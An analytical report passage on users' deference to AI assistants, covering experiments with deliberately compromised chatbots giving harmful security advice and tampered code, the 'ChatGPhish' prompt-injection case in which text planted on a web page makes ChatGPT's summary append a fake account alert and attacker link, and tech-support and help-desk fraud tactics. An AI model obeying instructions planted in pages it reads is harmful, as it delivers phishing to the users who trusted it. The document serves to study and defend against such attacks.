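| Topic | Harmful advice | Trusted the chatbot when its advice was good | Trusted the chatbot when its advice was harmful |
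|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 9 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| All topics | | 34 of 42 | 11 of 28 |

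Trust fell from 81% of tasks to 39% when the advice became harmful, so participants were responding to what the chatbot told them.

Users were most suspicious when they could see why the advice was dangerous. Someone who doesn't know how a screen lock works can still see the risk of leaving customer records open on an unattended laptop. Of the six people told not to encrypt the drive, three didn't follow that advice, a fourth encrypted a single folder, and the other two left the drive unencrypted.

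Antivirus programs can interfere with each other, but the advice to run a second one sounded plausible because it might catch what the first one missed. One participant called it "a smart move". The people who objected mostly did so because they already knew to run only one. Many people had no opinion about firewall ports.

Passwords are an exception, since nearly everyone has been told how to choose one. Even so, most participants who received the harmful advice created passwords that were short or built around names or single words. The chatbot had claimed that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues suggest that people used to each website having its own password rules may have taken this for another rule.

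The differences between topics are only suggestive. Four of six people trusted the antivirus advice and one of six trusted the screen-lock advice, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Screen locks are also a poor comparison because the chatbot meant to give good advice sometimes recommended delays of 30 minutes or more. Most people distrusted it on that topic even before the switch.

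If the pattern is real, users probably struggle to spot bad advice about Terminal commands, as they do with firewalls. Most Mac owners know why a three-letter password is weak, but have no idea what a disk-cleaning command should look like, so they can't recognize a bad one. Wanting to free up space also gives them a plausible reason to run it.

### Judging the advice by the directions

Participants often judged the chatbot by whether its directions matched what they saw on the screen. If its directions to a settings page were correct, they tended to trust it more, whether or not the setting it recommended was safe.

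Two participants' trust in the chatbot changed for reasons unrelated to the harmful part of its advice. One thought the advice to disable the screen lock was wrong and refused to follow it, but their trust rating still rose from 2 to 3, apparently because the chatbot had correctly explained where to find the setting. The other followed correct directions in the wrong program, found that nothing matched, and lost all trust in the chatbot.

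In a pilot study with three people, one person also stopped trusting the chatbot altogether after it gave bad directions and then bad password advice. Both versions of the chatbot sometimes described Windows menus incorrectly, and the researchers trained both to give correct directions for the main experiment.

Dependable help may make users easier to mislead by earning their trust on things they can check. They can tell within seconds whether a button is where the assistant said it would be, but they may never find out whether opening a port was safe. Months of accurate directions would therefore give them plenty of evidence that the assistant knows how to use a computer, but very little about whether its recommendations are sound. An attacker could exploit that trust with harmful instructions that get only the visible details right.

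Users can also benefit from relying on a chatbot after rejecting its advice. The chatbot told at least two people not to encrypt the drive, but they asked it how to do so anyway and received accurate directions. Relying on the chatbot for this was reasonable because they would have seen immediately if the directions were wrong.

### Distrusting the advice and following it anyway

Four participants gave the chatbot very low trust ratings but still completed the task with its help. Five others gave it low ratings and did not follow its advice.

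One of those who complied had never configured a firewall and, after following the harmful instructions, wrote, "I have little confidence in their correctness". Another asked several times how to make a secure password and got only suggestions such as "hope" and "light". This person was unsure whether to trust the chatbot but still made a password from the names of a person and a pet. A third wrote, "I dislike AI and I don't trust it", but opened the two firewall ports. However, the paper says elsewhere that this person did not complete the task.

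These people don't fit the usual picture of overreliance, in which someone follows a bad source because they overrate it. Lit and colleagues suggest that people who don't understand a topic fall back on whatever sounds like an expert. The participants could not go online, and the only way to question the chatbot's advice was to ask the chatbot. One said they would have wanted more sources before dealing with something as unfamiliar as encryption.

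Nobody in the experiment had a second source, so it measured how well people could resist bad advice using only what they already knew, not whether they would verify it. It also can't show whether people comply out of habit or because they have no alternative. A second source should help a great deal if they lack an alternative, but much less if they comply out of habit, because they would rarely use it.

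The size of the gap between distrust and compliance is also uncertain. After finishing each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were, and some may not have had doubts until they were asked. But the researchers classified ratings of 3 partly by what people did, so a doubtful person who followed the advice was more likely to count as trusting. That would make the gap look smaller than it was.

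Still, people who say they distrust chatbots may not be safe from them. The students in the phishing experiments described earlier also sometimes responded to emails in ways that did not match their own judgment. A campaign that persuades employees to be more skeptical of AI could change their survey answers without changing their behavior much.

### Whether the good advice made a difference

Every participant received three rounds of good advice before the harmful advice began. No group received harmful advice from the start, so the results can't show whether the good advice made people more compliant. The 12 of 15 participants who followed at least some of the harmful advice might have done so without the good advice.

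The researchers found no apparent link between trust in the harmful chatbot and the order of the tasks. They suggest that participants either had built up enough trust to excuse the bad advice or judged each answer without considering the chatbot's earlier performance. The claim about deference depends on something like the first interpretation. One participant's account fits neither very well. This person said they stopped "blindly following" the chatbot during the last two tasks because those involved a decision, while the earlier ones seemed to have only one way to do them.

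Five participants had not used an AI chatbot in the previous month. At least two of them, including the person who disliked AI, followed the harmful firewall advice. Recent use therefore wasn't necessary for compliance, though it could still have made compliance more likely. Most testers in Anthropic's coding study likewise approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early in the session.

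The task instructions may have influenced participants more than any trust they had built up. Participants had to ask the chatbot and, in the firewall task, leave the firewall "configured, and running based on the advice of the security AI chatbot". One participant, who thought the encryption advice was wrong, explained a middling trust rating by writing, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Participants also knew that researchers were observing them, and the laptop was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose by following bad advice.

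Lit and colleagues reply that employees are often in a similar position, because their company expects them to use its chatbot and get the job done. That is a fair defense for predicting what would happen after an attacker compromised a company's own support chatbot, but it is less relevant to someone at home with a full disk, whom nobody has told to obey ChatGPT.

A better experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to receive harmful advice on their first task, and the other half to receive it after several tasks with good advice. The researchers would give everyone internet access and ask for a secure laptop without mentioning whose advice to follow. If 50% of people complied without earlier help and 70% complied after it, the researchers would need more than 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

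In *The Invitation Trap*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 200 simulated users per method to test how often a compromised chatbot could lead users into a trap. The simulated users were language models playing assigned personalities, so the results are not evidence of how people behave.

### Security students and flawed code

People with more relevant knowledge should be harder to mislead. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested 21 people, mostly graduate students with formal security training. Participants used ChatGPT to write two short programs, one to store and display website comments and the other to encrypt and decrypt text. The researchers had arranged for the code participants got from ChatGPT to contain a security flaw in each program. They used one method to do this for eight participants and another for the other 13.

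Seven of the eight people in the first group submitted code containing both flaws, as did 10 of the 13 in the second. They had unlimited time, and most spent about half an hour on the programs.

None of the 21 identified an attack, and only two reported anything odd. One thought something was wrong with the website's connection but submitted flawed code anyway. The other noticed that the pasted text was not what they expected, attributed it to something a previous participant had left behind, and submitted clean code.

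For the group of 13, the code they pasted was different from the code on the screen. Someone could have read ChatGPT's answer carefully, found nothing wrong, and still submitted a flawed program. They could have caught the flaw only by rereading the code after pasting it, which few people would think to do, so this group's results are weaker evidence of carelessness than the other group's.

The tasks also asked for working programs and did not mention security. A student who would check a real website's code for flaws might not bother in an unpaid experiment. And because nobody wrote the programs without ChatGPT, the study can't show how many flaws the students would have introduced on their own.

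After the tasks, 17 of the 21 participants said they had definitely or probably considered that ChatGPT's answers might contain errors. But 13 said they had "rarely" or "never" considered that the code might be malicious or harmful.

A user who checks for mistakes can still miss sabotage. A programmer who expects mistakes runs the code, sees that it works and moves on. Code with a deliberately hidden flaw passes that test, because the attacker wants the victim to use it. Ordinary AI errors tend to show up as something that doesn't work, so experience with them prepares users poorly for sabotage.

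There is weak evidence that people who had thought more about malicious code tended to submit fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44, with a p-value of .04), while thinking about errors made almost no difference. If the result held up, it would suggest warning people about attackers and not just about mistakes. Seventeen of the 21 people submitted both flaws, however, so the correlation depends heavily on the other four. Ryu and colleagues reported correlations for nine factors. If none of the nine had any real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would appear significant.

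Programming expertise was only weakly associated with submitting fewer flaws, and the association could easily be due to chance. But all the participants had some relevant background, so the study provides little evidence about how they would compare with beginners.

The two experiments are good evidence that users who aren't naive also follow harmful advice from an assistant, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the assistant helped them earlier. Ryu and colleagues write that participants began with moderate trust, which turned into over-reliance under the pressure of the task. But they surveyed participants only before and after the session, and did not compare them with people who had used ChatGPT less.

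### An attacker's text inside a genuine answer

Assistants sometimes treat text in the web pages, emails and documents they read for users as instructions. An attacker may therefore be able to influence an assistant by planting text in those sources, without tampering with the assistant itself. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

*ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report by the security company Permiso, demonstrates the problem using a web page. The researchers added text to the page, then used a Firefox feature to ask ChatGPT for a summary of the page. ChatGPT gave an accurate summary, followed by an alert that a new device had been added to the user's account and a link to click. The alert was false, and the researchers had chosen the link. Nothing in the answer indicated that either had come from the page.

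The method worked on a project page on GitHub and on an ordinary web page the researchers had built. They could also make a QR code appear in ChatGPT's answer. A person who scans it opens the attacker's website on their phone, where any protection on their computer doesn't apply. Images in the answer loaded automatically, so the owner of the image's server could see the user's IP address and when ChatGPT had answered.

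Permiso had earlier found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, which could repeat an attacker's text when summarizing an email. Web pages give attackers more opportunities, because the victim only has to visit a page and ask for a summary, and no spam filter screens the page.

This is harder to spot than a malicious shared chat because the user asked the question and got a mostly correct answer from the real ChatGPT. As in the laptop experiment, the accurate part could make the rest seem credible. To stay safe, users would have to distrust a link directly below a summary they trust.

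Permiso, which sells security products, showed that the false alert could appear but did not test whether users would believe it. People who use ChatGPT every day might be more suspicious than newcomers, since an account alert at the end of a page summary is unusual. Those who did click might do so because they feared losing their account, as victims of ordinary phishing do, and not because ChatGPT had given them good advice before.

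It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Permiso reported it on April 29, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem. Permiso sent fuller instructions on May 1. OpenAI first classified the new report as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier one, which suggests it already knew about this problem or a similar one. eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported on May 31 that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed it, and had not been updated by September. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but had not added a reply by late June. OpenAI may since have changed how ChatGPT displays links and images without announcing it.

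## What support-desk fraud shows about following a helper's instructions

Criminals were posing as helpful experts on the phone long before they could use chatbots to do it. In a tech support scam, someone claiming to work for a company such as Microsoft or Apple offers to fix the victim's computer, talks them through a series of steps and takes their money. In a related fraud, a criminal phones a company's real help desk, pretends to be an employee without a password, and asks for one. Neither fraud depends on the victim having used an assistant, so both help show how readily people act on what merely looks like a support exchange.

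### From the first alarm to the payment

Real victims rarely record their calls, so researchers have relied on people who pretend to be victims. For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), researchers phoned 60 scammers while posing as computer users with little technical knowledge. In *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023), Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues studied 341 transcripts from scambaiters, who keep scammers talking to waste their time and often post the recordings on YouTube. The researchers found that most kinds of scam followed the same script: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money.

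A tech support scam often starts with a web page that displays a warning that the computer is infected, along with a phone number. Alert boxes flood the screen so that the visitor can't easily leave. The victim calls the number and reaches somebody who sounds like a technician. The scammer explains the problem and asks whether the victim would like help fixing it.

The scammer next gives the victim small tasks, such as visiting a website, typing in a code and downloading a program that lets the scammer control the computer remotely. In 60% of the calls researchers made for *Dial One for Scam*, this program was LogMeIn Rescue, a legitimate remote-support tool. Some of these tools warn users not to let strangers connect. Scammers worked the warnings into their explanations to reassure the researchers, or supplied older versions without them.

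Once connected, the scammer "diagnoses" the computer. In 67% of the calls, the scammer opened a list of Windows services and blamed hackers for the stopped ones, although many services are normally stopped. In 40%, the scammer ran a command that lists files and typed a message such as "Virus detected" while the list scrolled past. The message appeared when the list ended, so it looked as if Windows had found a virus. Some scammers also opened a web page about a virus and asked the researchers to read the description of the damage aloud.

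The scammers named a price after 17 minutes on average. Their support packages ranged from $69.99 to $999.99 and averaged about $291.

Scammers now often ask for much more. In a refund scam, the scammer uses remote access to make it look as if the victim has received too large a refund, then presses them to pay back the difference. For *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 scambaiters. Some said scammers had sent them to a bank to withdraw cash or to a shop for gift cards. One played car horn noises because scammers wanted proof that the "victim" was driving.

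Some early steps make the later ones easier. Once the victim installs the remote-access program, the scammer can do much of the work without them. The diagnosis also gives the victim apparent evidence from their own computer. The scammer says the list will show stopped services, and it does. Participants in the laptop experiment by Lit and colleagues judged the chatbot in much the same way, by whether its directions matched what they saw on the screen. The victim can confirm nearly everything the scammer says, but not that any of it is a sign of hackers.

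### Losses and victims' ages

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 47,794 complaints of tech and customer support fraud in 2025, with losses of $2.13 billion, up from 36,002 complaints and $1.46 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud and business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, cost people more in 2025. The table shows the figures by age. Its last row is the difference between the FBI's totals and the sum of its age groups.

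| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 405 | $2.3 million | $5,700 |
| 20–29 | 3,045 | $45.7 million | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | 4,864 | $119.3 million | $24,500 |
| 40–49 | 5,182 | $261.3 million | $50,400 |
| 50–59 | 5,512 | $283.5 million | $51,400 |
| 60 and over | 21,333 | $1,040.7 million | $48,800 |
| Not given | 7,453 | $381.8 million | $51,200 |

People aged 60 and over made 45% of the complaints and suffered 49% of the losses, but their average loss was about the same as that of people in their forties and fifties. A few very large losses can raise these averages a lot. The FBI also received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collected gold from the victim, with an average loss of about $430,000. Some of these scammers posed as technicians and others as government officials.

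Between 2024 and 2025, losses to tech support fraud rose by only 6% among people aged 60 and over, but more than doubled among everyone else, including people who gave no age. Younger adults probably use chatbots more, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. People aged 60 and over accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise from 2023 to 2024, and a gradual change in people's habits would be unlikely to switch from one age group to another so quickly. More than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, so changes in how scammers collect money, or whom they target, may matter more. Only 574 of the complaints mentioned AI, though victims would have little reason to mention an assistant that played no part in the scam.

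### Whether small steps lead to large ones

None of these sources shows when real victims become suspicious and hang up. The researchers who made the 60 calls followed the scammers' instructions exactly, and scambaiters stay on the line deliberately. *Dial One for Scam* assumed that about 2% of visitors to scam pages pay, but took that rate from a study of fake antivirus software.

Phone companies could learn more from the length of calls with scammers. The researchers calculated that nearly all scammers would name a price within 41 minutes, so anyone who stays on the line longer has probably paid. Shorter calls might show roughly how far other victims got in the scam.

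Even good data on when people hang up could be misleading. Suppose 900 people call a scammer. One hundred would follow any instruction, while each of the other 800 has a 50% chance of hanging up at every step.

| Step | Callers who reach it | Callers who complete it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 56% |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The share of callers who comply rises at each step because the wary ones leave and the trusting ones make up more of those who remain. Nobody has changed, although it looks as if each completed task made the next one easier. To test whether small tasks do make people more compliant, researchers have to randomly assign some people to receive a small request first and others to receive only the large one.

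In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that people who had answered a few questions about household products by phone were more likely to agree, a few days later, to let a team spend two hours in their home listing the products they had. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is a common explanation for why scammers begin with small tasks.

Later research offers only modest support for the foot-in-the-door effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes repeating Freedman and Fraser's original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. A small first request made people significantly more compliant in Ukraine in 2003, but not in Poland that year or in either country in 2013. The paper adds that research reviews tend to find small effects, and that nobody has since obtained one as large as the original. A small effect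 could still help a scammer who speaks to hundreds of people, but it would not explain why somebody hands over $50,000.

Psychologists also disagree about why the effect occurs. According to the self-perception explanation, people who agree to a small favor come to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. Dolinski (2009) presents evidence that he considers a serious challenge to this explanation. The explanation also fits scam calls poorly, because victims believe the caller is doing them a favor.

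Wood and colleagues suggest two other influences. Scammers keep reminding victims that they are there to help, which may make victims feel they owe something in return. A victim who has spent half an hour on a series of tasks has in effect accepted the scammer's story and may be reluctant to go back on it. Both are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from what scammers said and could not test whether either one affected real victims.

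If the foot-in-the-door effect is at work, complying with small requests makes people more compliant even when the requests achieve nothing. The claim about assistants depends on the small requests working. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving half of the participants a series of commands that visibly solve problems, and the other half commands that do nothing noticeable. If complying alone makes people more compliant, both groups should be about equally likely to run a suspicious command afterwards. If dependable help makes them more compliant, the people whose problems were solved should be more likely to run it.

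### When the help desk is the target

In the other kind of support fraud, a criminal asks a genuine support worker for help. A lawsuit over a 2023 cyberattack on Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, describes an unusually simple example.

Clorox had paid Cognizant, an IT services company, to run its employee service desk since 2013. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025), desk staff were supposed to verify callers with a Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox sued Cognizant in the Superior Court of California on July 22, 2025, and estimated its damages at about $380 million. Its complaint alleges that a criminal phoned the desk and asked for a password, and that Cognizant's staff provided one with "no authentication questions asked" (quoted in Security Boulevard's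 *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit*, 2025).

Clorox included three partial transcripts in its lawsuit. In one, which Carrier Management (2025) quotes, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one. Clorox says the agents could have asked for an employee number or the name of the caller's manager.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. Cyber Daily quotes it blaming Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system".

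*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported on March 25, 2026 that a California judge had just dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but allowed most of the lawsuit to continue. Clorox's other claims, listed in TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*, were gross negligence, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. At the time of the March report, no court had ruled on whether Clorox's claims were true.

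If the transcripts are accurate and complete enough to be fair, they show why it is hard to verify someone who asks for a password reset. People usually prove who they are by entering their password, but the caller doesn't have one. An agent who hears the same request from genuine employees all day could easily get used to granting it.

That would resemble the habit of deference people may form with assistants, but the published parts of the case don't establish that such a habit existed. Poor training or pressure to finish calls quickly could have had the same result, even on an agent's first day. Help desks that record their calls could test for a habit by comparing how often new and experienced agents check a caller's identity.

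Other help desks do check. *Domijn* (2026) describes phone calls that researchers made to four help desks at companies that register Dutch internet domains. Anyone who takes over an organization's domain can redirect its website and receive its email. The researchers called only about their own domains. They gave the owner's name and email address, claimed that the password-reset email had not arrived, and tried to get the password by phone or have the email sent to another address.

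All four attempts failed. Two desks asked for a copy of an identity card, one could do nothing without a customer number, and one told the researchers to call back from the phone number on file. The paper contrasts this with a 2017 study by Chung and colleagues, in which callers could arrange a lot by phone.

With only four attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 50%. The researchers also deliberately avoided pressuring the staff, whereas a criminal might have pressured them. None of the companies alerted the account holder to the attempt, so a criminal could have kept trying. But the calls suggest that an agent who is accustomed to handling routine requests can still check each one, if asking for proof is part of the routine.

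### How the conversation replaces proof of identity

In both frauds, people assume who the other person is from the kind of conversation they are having. The victim of a fake technician hears a professional greeting, a diagnosis and perhaps a transfer to a supervisor. A help-desk agent hears a caller claim to be an employee who can't log in. A stranger can supply all of this, so none of it is evidence of who is speaking.

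Scammers check their callers' identities more carefully than the callers check theirs. Alsyefi and colleagues learned that some fake warning pages display a code, which scammers ask for to screen out scambaiters who never saw the page. Scammers may also ask for a ZIP code and hang up if it doesn't match the caller's phone number. Some call centers ignore calls from free internet phone services, which scambaiters often use.

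A request for a code probably sounds like ordinary customer service to a victim, since real companies routinely ask for case numbers. Wood and colleagues also describe scammers "verifying" a victim's Social Security number to seem official. The victim may feel reassured by this identity check, although nobody has checked the scammer's identity.

A shared chat can mislead people in a similar way, because its numbered steps and copy button suggest that an assistant wrote the advice. The comparison with help desks is looser because an agent who resets a password is granting a request, while the Mac owner who pastes a command is following an instruction. They may have different reasons for not checking.

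### Fear, urgency and other differences from assistants

Phone scammers often frighten and rush people, whereas someone who asks an assistant about disk space is usually calm and has chosen to ask. If people comply with scammers mostly out of fear, phone scams are weak evidence of how people treat an assistant's advice.

Fear and urgency are most obvious in scams by fake government officials. In the calls that Wood and colleagues studied, these scammers threatened victims with arrest, angrily told them not to interrupt, and offered a way out only if they acted immediately. Tech support scammers also tell frightening stories about hackers, but they tend to be polite, build rapport and explain each step. On average, they talk for 17 minutes before mentioning a price.

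Not every victim starts out frightened. Alsyefi and colleagues cite earlier research on scammers who use search ads and manipulated search results to attract people to fake support services. Someone who finds a scammer's number this way while looking for help with a printer is in much the same position as the person who found the malicious disk-space chat.

Some evidence also suggests that fear and authority are not especially persuasive. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) showed 12 people in Munich 25 fake messages and asked whether they would respond to each. The researchers presented each of five stories as an ordinary email, a personalized email, a text message, a voice message and a pop-up. The table shows the share of positive answers for each story.

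| Appeal | Story | Would respond, all formats | Would respond, voice message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | Early access to an Amazon sale | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Trust | Updated Netflix account details | 33% | 1 of 12 |
| Fear | PayPal account frozen after unusual activity | 27% | 1 of 12 |
| Curiosity | Shared folder about an office party | 23% | 0 of 12 |
| Authority | Urgent request from a company's finance chief | 13% | 1 of 12 |

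The stories differed in many ways besides the emotion they appealed to, so the order of the rows may not mean much. Participants only said what they would do, and they may have been wary in a laboratory. The low numbers for voice messages are weak evidence about real calls, because participants heard a computer-generated recording that couldn't answer questions or respond to their doubts. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that attackers need to frighten people, since the most successful story offered people something they wanted, as the disk-space chat did.

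A phone scammer also controls the pace of the conversation. *Dial One for Scam* reports that in five transcribed calls, scammers spoke an average of 1,367 words and the supposed victims 530. Someone reading a chat answer can stop, reread a command and look it up in another tab without offending anyone, which should make harmful instructions easier to resist in a chat than on the phone.

But a phone scammer also has to persuade people to do something they would notice, such as withdrawing their savings. Pasting a command takes seconds and seems harmless, so an attacker may need much less pressure to get someone to do it. The lack of fear in a chat could therefore mean that people have less reason to stop and think, as well as less pressure to comply.

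The timing of these frauds is a more serious problem for using them as evidence about assistants. The 60 recorded calls were made at least six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People were already installing programs and paying strangers because a plausible helper had told them to, so the weakness does not depend on chatbots.

Assistants might still have made the problem worse. The FBI's figures don't include how much anyone uses an assistant, so they can't show whether people who regularly use assistants fall for fake technicians more often. Assistants could also reduce this kind of fraud, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a faulty printer has less need to search for a support number and so may be less likely to reach a scammer.

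## Assistant answers that show users how to check

If months of help can teach people to paste commands without looking, answers written differently might teach them to look first. Take the disk-space request again. The shortest useful answer is a command with a copy button:

```
rm -rf ~/Library/Caches/*
```

A longer answer could put the following around the same command:

> You should quit your apps before running this command, which permanently deletes temporary files they can usually rebuild. "rm" means remove, "-rf" means include folders and don't ask for confirmation, and the rest is the path to the Caches folder in your own Library. To see what would be deleted, you can first run `du -sh ~/Library/Caches/*`, which lists the items and their sizes without deleting anything. You can check either command by typing `man rm` or `man du` to open your Mac's own manual, or by going to Apple's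 support website yourself and searching for advice on storage. Neither command needs the internet or your password. You should stop if a command for clearing files contains a web address or a long string of random characters, or if something asks for your password.

The explanation comes from the assistant, so reading it doesn't verify the answer. The compromised chatbot in Lit and colleagues' experiment also gave reasons for its harmful advice. The preview is better evidence, because users see their own files listed before anything happens to those files. The manual and Apple's website are independent of the assistant, as long as users find the website without following a link.

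The advice about when to stop would have helped the person in Huntress's disk-space case, where a script asked for the "System Password". But it applies only to clearing files, because installing software through Terminal usually does require downloading something.

Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but with meals, medical questions and news stories instead of Terminal commands.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

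Making people think before they see an AI's suggestion reduces overreliance, but much of it remains. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos analyzed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to think first, for instance by giving their own answer or waiting for the suggestion to appear. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

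| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI after a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points when they saw them immediately and by 22 points when they had to think first, so the prompts prevented a little under half of the damage. The prompts may also have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. This follows from overall accuracy, which was about the same either way.

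The prompts worked better for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Among people who scored high on it, the prompts raised the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right, despite wrong advice, from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. De Jong describes a later experiment, run with three colleagues, in which people engaged with such prompts when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI.

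Most Mac owners don't know which command would clear space on their disk, so asking them to propose one first would achieve little. They could still predict something simpler, such as which folder the command will empty, and compare their prediction with the preview.

### Asking people to question a step

Such questions may help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people are better at spotting flawed claims when an assistant prompts them to reason about its answer.

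A test with AI-written plans was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

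People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of question helps, although the paper's abstract credits the assumption questions with reducing overreliance. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task and the participant's traits, people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people who answered no questions.

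Participants rated the two kinds of questions together as more helpful than either kind alone, but answering both did not make them significantly more accurate.

The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks. Several had gone straight to the draft, and the questions made them go back and read the plan they had skipped. One person then noticed that the AI had assumed access to information the task didn't provide. A question such as "Which folder will this empty?" might likewise get a Mac user to read the command, though reading it isn't enough to understand it.

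### Stating uncertainty

An assistant could also tell users how sure it is, so that they know which answers to check. But users may rely on its stated confidence instead of checking.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could also search the web and open links. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw no sign of uncertainty.

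Highlighting the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing scores for each step made them search the web less and open fewer links. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions may have been too hard, and the scores may not have been very informative, because language models are often confident when they are wrong.

An interview in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) suggests why people might check less. One chatbot user took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked" its answer and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Another saw confidence as a guide to how much research to do personally, so the same label could affect whether people check in different ways.

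Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with various confidence labels and sources. The labels and sources slightly changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever label they saw. The experiment measured opinions of the answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have checked more.

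How an assistant expresses uncertainty also affects how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version worked less well. Another study, cited by Warren and colleagues, found that highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

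Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty would help users catch only an honest assistant's mistakes. An attacker can claim to be certain, and a user who has learned to check only when an assistant expresses doubt would have no reason to check.

### Warnings about AI error

General warnings are common and easy to add. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major chatbot companies tell users their assistants can make mistakes and advise them to double-check the answers. Evidence on whether such warnings work is mixed, even within a single paper.

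Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments that began at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mixture of colors. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

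In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI always got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages two groups of equal size.

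| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the advice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

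The warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants and included a group that never received advice. This time, the warning made no significant difference while people had AI advice. The task was easy, since people without advice made errors on only 4% of these pictures. People given bad advice made errors on about a third of them, even after a warning.

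Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the advice stopped. They point out that people who had not been warned then made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI advice, while people who had been warned did not. But the two groups that had received advice did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected them.

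People who followed the bad advice were often aware that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with AI advice said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A warning that the AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to change their behavior much. It might do more if it specified when to be suspicious, as the last paragraph of the longer disk-space answer does.

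These warnings were also about mistakes. The students in Ryu and colleagues' coding experiment mostly knew that ChatGPT could be wrong but had rarely considered that its code might be malicious. They would have learned little they needed from a notice about mistakes.

### Whether an assistant's checking teaches people to check

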